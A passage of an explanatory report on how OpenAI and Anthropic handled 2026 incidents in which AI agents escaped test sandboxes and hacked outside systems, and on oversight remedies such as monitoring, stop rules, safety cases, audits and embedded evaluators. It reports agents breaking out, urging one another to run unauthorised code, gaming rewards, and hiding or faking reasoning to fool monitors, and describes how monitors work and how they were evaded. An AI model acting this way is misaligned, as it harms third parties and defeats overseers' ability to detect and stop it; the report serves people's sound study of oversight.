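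Someone also had to act on the warning. OpenAI already had an alert on June 27 and the test went on, so another alert might not have been enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was an 80% chance that engineers would have had monitors running on these tests by July 8, an 80% chance that the older monitors would have flagged the attack in time, and a 60% chance that the person on call would have stopped the tests. The chance of preventing the break-in would then have been only 38% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6). If a firm instruction to stop had raised the last figure to 95%, the total would have been 61%.

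A faster response could also have failed. If OpenAI had opened its incident in late May but only rebuilt the package service, the agents might well have found another way out, as they did on July 8. To prevent that, the company would probably have had to cut off their access to the service altogether or stop the tests until someone understood what the agents were doing.

Two other changes, which the Times doesn't mention among the employees' requests, might have helped with fewer resources. OpenAI could have run the tests with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. It later found that this reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100. But the agents shared their discoveries, so a single success could still have helped hundreds of others. OpenAI would also have learned less about what an unrestricted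 model could do. The second change was to drop the tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI did respond well to monitoring in another case around the same time. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that staff used for long tasks, including mathematical research. OpenAI monitored its limited internal use and discovered behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company stopped access, studied the failures, added new tests, then restored limited access. This is only one case, and an employee using a model for everyday work can notice trouble that nobody would see during an unattended test. Still, the case makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have paused the hacking tests if the monitors had been running and someone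 had understood what they found.

Monitoring these particular tests would probably have given OpenAI a good chance to prevent the break-in, provided that whoever received the alert was ready to stop the tests. The evidence that any positive answer to the emails would have done so is much weaker.

### What outsiders still don't know

The independent investigation can't settle much of this because OpenAI asked the outside firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That leaves out the emails, the observation in May, the alert in June and the response to the outage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's longer technical report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore know that on-call staff let a test continue in June, but not what those staff thought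 the message board was for.

OpenAI has also dismissed two people who could have helped fill in the gaps. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the attack, but Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR.

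In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak". OpenAI hasn't published the details of the alleged misconduct, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, a colleague who knows when the emails were sent or why the June test continued now has more reason to keep quiet.

### How hindsight makes the warnings look clearer

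OpenAI's timeline of 16 events begins with the agent's note about a missing file. The agent doubted that anyone would answer. A researcher who came across the note on May 12 would probably have found it mildly funny. The note looks ominous now because investigators worked backwards from the break-in and had no reason to list the strange notes that led nowhere.

The emails may have gained importance in the same way. If staff sent executives 40 complaints about different weaknesses that spring, the two about monitoring would have stood out only after July.

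OpenAI's admission was worded more strongly each time it was repeated. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should" instead of "could". Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, went further, because an earlier response does not always prevent an attack.

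But some of the criticism doesn't rely on hindsight. In May, a team saw that the agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to know that a barrier had failed. An executive could also have easily checked the employees' worry about monitoring at the time by asking for a list of the tests that the monitors covered. The hacking tests would have been missing from it.

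## What the laboratories committed after the 2026 incidents

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for the kind of test that two of its employees had worried about months earlier. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission during security tests that should have had no internet access. During August, both companies described the engineers, compute and schedule time they were putting into oversight. Some of that effort had begun before the incidents, and some ended within weeks.

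### Engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 people began in early April and was not a response to the incidents, although the company published its account a month after disclosing them. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and partly because the company was using far more autonomous agents. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic therefore acted on an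 internal warning before any public disaster, which is rare among publicly known cases.

The 150 people Anthropic says it reassigned would be less than 3% of the roughly 5,300 it employed by the end of September, though the share was probably higher in April, when the company was presumably smaller. Other companies could copy its rule for when people returned. Anthropic says each team had to meet strict criteria before anyone went back to their old work, and that most teams had met them by early summer. With a fixed return date, engineers could have gone back to product work before they had finished. Anthropic didn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

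Anthropic admits that the effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it usually checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The April warning was mostly about thieves and about agents working inside the company, and the engineers seem to have dealt with both fairly well. But the July incidents happened on another firm's computers, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake.

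OpenAI reportedly moved 25% of its production engineers to security temporarily. In its August 26 account, the company didn't confirm that figure. It wrote only that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", and gave no headcount or conditions for their return. Even if the 25% is right, it's hard to compare with Anthropic's 150 without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI has.

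### What a 20% monitoring overhead means

OpenAI committed compute mainly to monitoring. Since August, it has required monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is tested with tools or trained with them through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that score well. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools.

Monitoring happens in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of one. If a detector flags something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. This saves compute because the expensive checks run only on suspicious cases. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output,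 which happens during RL and testing as well as in customer use.

The 20% overhead is a share of the computing power used for monitored inference, not of all OpenAI's chips. Suppose OpenAI has 100,000 chips and uses 60% of them for inference. If monitors cover 30% of that inference, they cover the work of 18,000 chips, and a 20% overhead takes another 3,600, or 3.6% of the total. These shares are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, but even if monitors covered all the inference in this example, the overhead would be only 12% of the company's chips.

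The total compute used for monitoring should have grown since August, because the monitors cover more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use with tools. If coverage in the example rose from 30% to 80% at the same rate of overhead, monitoring would go from 3.6% to 9.6% of all compute. However, ordinary chat may take less compute to check than a long hacking test, so the real increase could be smaller.

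OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra compute, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. It therefore has a good reason to reduce the overhead, either by building more efficient detectors or by checking less. If OpenAI announced next year that the overhead had fallen to 10%, outsiders couldn't tell which it had done without also knowing how much misbehaviour the monitors caught.

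Experts estimate that the compute used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but nobody outside OpenAI knows the total cost of the investigation.

### How quickly someone has to act

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

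The August rule makes stopping the default when staff are uncertain about a serious alert. In June, on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules require few resources until someone uses them, but they might have been more useful in June than another cluster of chips.

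The two limits still allow an agent to keep working for about an hour after the system first detects something, which is a long time for agents as fast as those in the July attack. When one of those agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Anthropic chose a faster response for its own tests. It built a classifier that detects when a model is aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. But it can only block what it detects, and each false alarm ruins a legitimate test. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for its overhead.

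### Pauses in training and testing

Both companies also gave up schedule time, in some cases more than once.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it used for RL | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier RL tasks | Several weeks for the RL tasks; the tests and most RL had resumed by August 31 |
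| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The pauses differed widely in scope. OpenAI wrote in September that research as a whole did not halt during its two-week pause and that work on products continued. Constantin reported on August 19 that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, but by the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed that it had paused its riskier RL tasks for several weeks. Both can be true if the rest of Anthropic's training continued at full speed.

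OpenAI accepted some loss of speed. Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business. The largest run had been on hold while OpenAI collected more evidence about how its models behaved. It restarted on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* post, two days after OpenAI had described it as still on hold.

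Anthropic's earlier pauses came from warnings that would have been easy to ignore. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning rewards meant for honesty by piling on disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model that predated these habits, and changed the tasks. Three days is a small loss, but the evidence was only some odd comments in code. This can fairly be compared with OpenAI's response in May, when a team saw an agent using a message board and the runs continued.

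The April freeze was a bigger commitment. Anthropic was producing RL tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. So the company stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks because they were broken, badly set up, or possible for a model to cheat on, and it returned them to use only after repairs. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. More automated checking wouldn't have fixed those mistakes, which kept faulty tasks in training too long.

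Anthropic also tested what might have happened without the checks by training a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitors. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that faulty tasks can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how much the April freeze achieved, because a normal training run would have mixed the faulty tasks with many sound ones.

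### Google and Meta

Google has had similar incidents, and confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. In September, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI describes its part as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. An outside assessor may find that a monitoring team is too small, but accepting an assessment doesn't commit a company to adding staff. Meta's framework had already promised resources for risk work, but didn't specify an amount.

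### The failed stop on September 20

OpenAI's new arrangements were soon tested. On September 20, an internal research model got limited internet access during a training run that should have had none. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

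The monitoring worked this time, alerting OpenAI within minutes. In July, agents had spent days inside other companies' systems before anyone at OpenAI noticed. The alert came in half of OpenAI's target time, but that target counts from when the monitors first detect something, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Stopping the run went much worse. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, responders should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the model got out. They ended it roughly two hours after that. It isn't clear why. They may have believed that the automatic stop had worked, or known that it hadn't and needed time to find another way to stop the run.

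The monitors had worked, so more monitoring compute would not have helped. The failure was in the stop mechanism, which needs much less compute, and OpenAI might have found it by triggering a stop on a harmless run every week and checking that the run ended. In August the company had described fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as an "end goal", so perhaps staff shouldn't have been relying on it yet.

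OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page dates to November 9. Control Room can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams no longer have to create their own way of shutting down a job. If it works as described, it fixes the mechanical fault of September 20, but it does not shorten the time a responder takes to decide whether to give the order.

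### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and the next Claude

DT Next reported that in late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns in internal tests. OpenAI gave up any revenue from the model before any customer had been harmed. In 2025, it had released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, despite some testers' unease.

The decision was easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers could keep using that while the company held back the newer version. OpenAI also received very bad publicity that week. It disclosed that its agents had accessed US government websites, and Australia's prime minister revealed that they had breached a Medicare statistics portal, a breach that OpenAI had taken 84 days to report to the agency that ran the portal. Another failure would have been very expensive by then,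 and the cost-benefit calculation suggested that a company in that position should be more willing to accept the expense of caution, so the same researchers might have got a different answer in the spring.

Keeping a model off the market addresses only part of the danger. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. If staff keep using GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, it needs as much monitoring as before.

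Anthropic held back earlier in development, delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the files that contain the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

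Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic would probably lose less than that, since it could use the same chips and researchers for other work in the meantime.

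The delay goes beyond what Anthropic's policy seems to require. Since the February rewrite, the policy no longer makes the company pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, and Amodei's description of the race suggests that the company had no such lead in November. Anthropic's executives deserve credit for waiting anyway, but the policy would let them go ahead next time.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the prospectus had already mentioned a delayed training run, so the rise doesn't prove that investors like delays. But it does weaken the claim that they will punish a newly listed company for announcing one.

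### What was left after the pauses

Both OpenAI pauses have ended. The company resumed training its most capable models on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and also reported one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

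A pause that uncovers security flaws is more useful than one that only waits for criticism to fade, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. The word "trivially" does not rule out a route that takes some effort, and these agents had already shown that they would make that effort.

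In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the claim when they reported it on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

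The staff's movements are harder to trace. Before the July incidents, most of the teams in Anthropic's April effort had met their criteria for returning. Anthropic may have moved more people since. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, read Amodei's essay as saying that a significant number of researchers were moving from capabilities to alignment and safety work. OpenAI gave no return date for the people it redirected in August. They may have stayed, or returned to product work one at a time without an announcement.

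The more lasting changes at OpenAI are to its rules and systems. ITHome reports that OpenAI's frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet, so a future research team can't simply switch access on to save time. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor the test as it runs. Those organisations will presumably have to find the staff for this themselves.

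OpenAI's newest proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, is that nobody should continue a frontier RL run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" for AI and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous.

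By November, according to ITHome, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process and conceded that they would slow its releases. Safety cases could also shift the burden of proof to the team that wants to continue a run. The two employees who emailed executives had to convince them to slow down a test, whereas the new requirement makes the team show that its run is safe and find staff to write the argument and gather the evidence. The document could still become a formality, written by people who already know that the run will go ahead.

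Outsiders may soon know more about whether that is happening, because OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest RL run. In the suit he filed in November, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

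### Why employees were still worried in November

Many employees don't think these commitments are enough. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article published on November 24. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers will find a fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

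Mills's sources have a technical worry that is partly about monitoring, where OpenAI has put so much compute. They say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a false version to satisfy the people watching. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI's first-stage detectors should help because they inspect a model's internal activity rather than what it writes. But the investigators that take over from them use the model's reasoning where they can, so false reasoning could still lead them to dismiss a real case.

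Multiple employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its share listing five days before the article appeared, so the concern about money isn't surprising. In public, though, the executives sound alarmed. Sam Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei has repeatedly urged a slower pace. Employees may be judging executives by what they see at work, where the companies are still building more powerful models.

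OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the delay in pretraining and said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also rejected some insiders' preference for keeping the most powerful models inside the company, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

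Both replies describe real sacrifices by the companies, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks executives never give anything up for safety. It is a less convincing answer to employees who believe that nobody knows how to control these models. A six-week delay is a sensible start if better security and a few more months of alignment research would solve the problem. But if the researchers who want to stop training are right, Anthropic will face the same problem in January with a more powerful model on the way. Mills's sources are anonymous and disagree with each other, so her article can't establish which group is right or how many colleagues share either view.

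## Arrangements that would make spending follow warnings

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work or moved engineers in 2026, their executives decided how much to commit and when to stop. Several proposals would take part of that decision away from executives by setting resources aside in advance, giving other people a veto or letting outsiders examine the decision. NASA and BP tried versions of these proposals after fatal accidents that staff had warned about.

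### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's management practices as much as the foam.

The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and its workforce had shrunk from about 30,000 to about 17,500. Managers were also working towards February 19, 2004, the launch date for a section of the International Space Station. NASA headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to it.

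While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam made three requests for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain any. Managers saw no need for pictures without proof that the damage was serious, which the engineers couldn't provide without pictures. The board pointed out that the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required someone to show that it was safe.

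The board wanted an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so a shuttle manager who disliked its decisions could not cut its budget. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA set up such an authority in early 2005. About a year later it moved the authority into the engineering departments at its centres, closer to the work but also to the people running the programmes. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men didn't appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

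The objectors therefore got a reasoned answer from the person who would be blamed for a disaster, although they didn't stop the launch. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew. But it had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so it's hard to tell how much the new authority contributed.

### BP's refinery at Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report describes several internal warnings. A 2002 study had linked the plant's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Two months before the explosion, consultants who surveyed the staff reported an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. A planning document from the month of the explosion listed the risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18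 months.

BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999, and it set another 25% target for 2005. Maintenance spending rose shortly before the explosion, but investigators found that much of the increase went on meeting environmental rules and dealing with breakdowns, so the extra money did little to prevent an explosion.

A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its plants were safe. A company can reduce slips and falls without making an explosion less likely. The panel also found that BP hadn't always provided enough resources for preventing major accidents, but it couldn't establish whether BP had deliberately withheld money to cut costs.

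BP accepted the panel's proposal for an independent monitor who would report to its board for five years. His job covered the company's American refineries, so he had no reason to look at the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion on the rig killed 11 people in April 2010.

Both cases resemble OpenAI's in that the people with a schedule to keep also controlled what the worried staff needed. The comparison is weaker on remedies, because refinery engineers knew how to repair a worn pipe, while AI researchers may not know how to make a model safe, so extra money might achieve little. NASA also had no competitor about to launch its own shuttle. But an AI laboratory can stop a test and lose only time, whereas Columbia's crew were already in orbit when the engineers asked for pictures.

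### A reserved share of compute

A laboratory could promise a fixed share of its compute to oversight, but it would need to define what counts as the total. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 for research and the rest to serve customers. A promise of 5% means 5,000 chips if the total includes those that serve customers, and 2,000 if it doesn't. The laboratory would also need to set a date for measuring the total, as OpenAI's ambiguous 20% pledge showed.

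Even a large reserve of chips for safety work may not help with a new warning. If planned research uses all 5,000 chips in the reserve, a team that discovers a danger can only take chips from another safety project. The company could keep 1,000 of them free for new warnings and let the head of safety assign them without anyone else's approval. Until they are needed, it could use them for jobs that staff can stop within an hour.

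No laboratory seems to have published a promise like this. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the nearest figure, which is OpenAI's estimate of how much compute its monitors use. OpenAI wouldn't break a promise by using less. But the amount is at least tied to the activity that creates the risk, so it should rise when OpenAI runs more agents.

It is easier to announce a sum of money than an arrangement that ties spending to warnings. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, or about 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

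The main danger of a reserve is that the company spends it on the wrong risk, as BP did with its extra maintenance money. Executives may also treat the minimum as a maximum and tell a worried team that safety already has its 5%. Someone outside the product teams should have the power to move the reserve between risks and ask for more, much like the power the Columbia board wanted for its technical authority.

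### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a team that checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that directors need one because most outside directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If the head of risk reports that monitoring is adequate, the chief auditor can tell the directors how far to trust that report.

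An auditor could have confirmed the complaint about OpenAI's unmonitored tests without knowing much about AI, then reported it to the directors, who can order executives to pay for the missing monitoring. Schuett also suggests that auditors attend meetings to check whether staff are really following a safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

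*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what auditors might examine. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed to check logging, access controls and incident response. Audits of governance, such as who can override a safety committee, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. An auditor looking into refused requests would mostly be doing governance work.

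Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after three releases. More frequent audits take time from the engineers who are supposed to be fixing problems. They therefore recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies.

Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The Baker panel found that BP's auditors concentrated on whether refineries complied with the rules, and that BP sometimes failed to fix the problems they reported. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture an audit team.

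Schuett found no sign that the leading laboratories had an internal audit function. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance but lets them choose how to organise it.

### Safety cases before training continues

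A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to prove that it is safe, instead of requiring engineers to prove danger, as happened with Columbia. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a way to justify deploying a system. OpenAI's September proposal applies them earlier, before a model has finished training.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how a training run would be reviewed. The training team writes an argument covering how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately assessing the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

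The requirement still applies after the run starts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If staff discover a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately start its plan to pause every affected run.

This could move engineers to the monitoring team quite effectively. If the dissent report points out that nobody is available to read alerts overnight, the training lead will want the monitoring team to have two more people, because the run can't start without them. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case in performance reviews. That gives managers some credit for prevention, which Repenning and Sterman found was rare.

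The reviewers' vetoes are valuable because OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive. But the named reviewers are all senior managers, and a chief executive could presumably replace one who used the veto too often. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes as well. He called the guidelines "a good aspirational list" but doubted that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model. A list of known failures also may not include the failure that occurs. He wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, so that staff don't record a near miss as a success.

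A team can also complete the documents without thinking hard about the risk. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in the autumn, argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agreed that people determined to game a rule will find a way, though he still wanted rules and laws. Paperwork does have these limits, but a veto or an automatic pause doesn't rely on everyone having the right attitude.

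Safety cases could also delay repairs. If a released model starts giving dangerous advice, the fix may need more reinforcement learning, and customers would keep using the faulty model while colleagues argued over the dissent report. A company could exempt small repair runs, as long as training teams couldn't describe a large run as a repair.

OpenAI has begun using safety cases. In November it said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. It had already introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company. Researchers found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, so somebody will have to argue that the next training run is safe.

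### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that laboratories let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

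An evaluator with that access could notice that executives had refused a request to monitor a test, and could publish that fact. The refusal would then harm the company more if something went wrong, which gives executives more reason to fund the request. But evaluators can't assign engineers. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings carry little weight in decisions.

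Anthropic started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

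| Evaluator | What it will examine | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
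| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given |

thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, so none is likely to examine how executives answer requests for resources. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also consider the agreements a retreat.

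OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that executives refused to pay for monitors, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm a claim.

Another difficulty is keeping evaluators financially independent. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026),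 "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Paying evaluators from a shared fund, and having someone other than the laboratories choose them, would reduce the dependence. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work, although they may be able to afford less of it.

Small teams can't check much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, while Anthropic has six people from METR. If each of the six spent 30 hours a week reading transcripts at ten minutes per transcript, they would read 1,080 a week, while Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000. The evaluators would do better to read a sample and spend the rest of their time checking how the company chooses what its own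 staff read.

Giving outsiders access also creates a new way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers used a flaw in an app built by one of its researchers to steal a key to its account for publicly available models. METR believes they didn't get any of the sensitive data that companies share with it. A laboratory can reasonably hold evaluators to strict security requirements, but it could also use security as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing document.

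### Investigations into the causes of an incident

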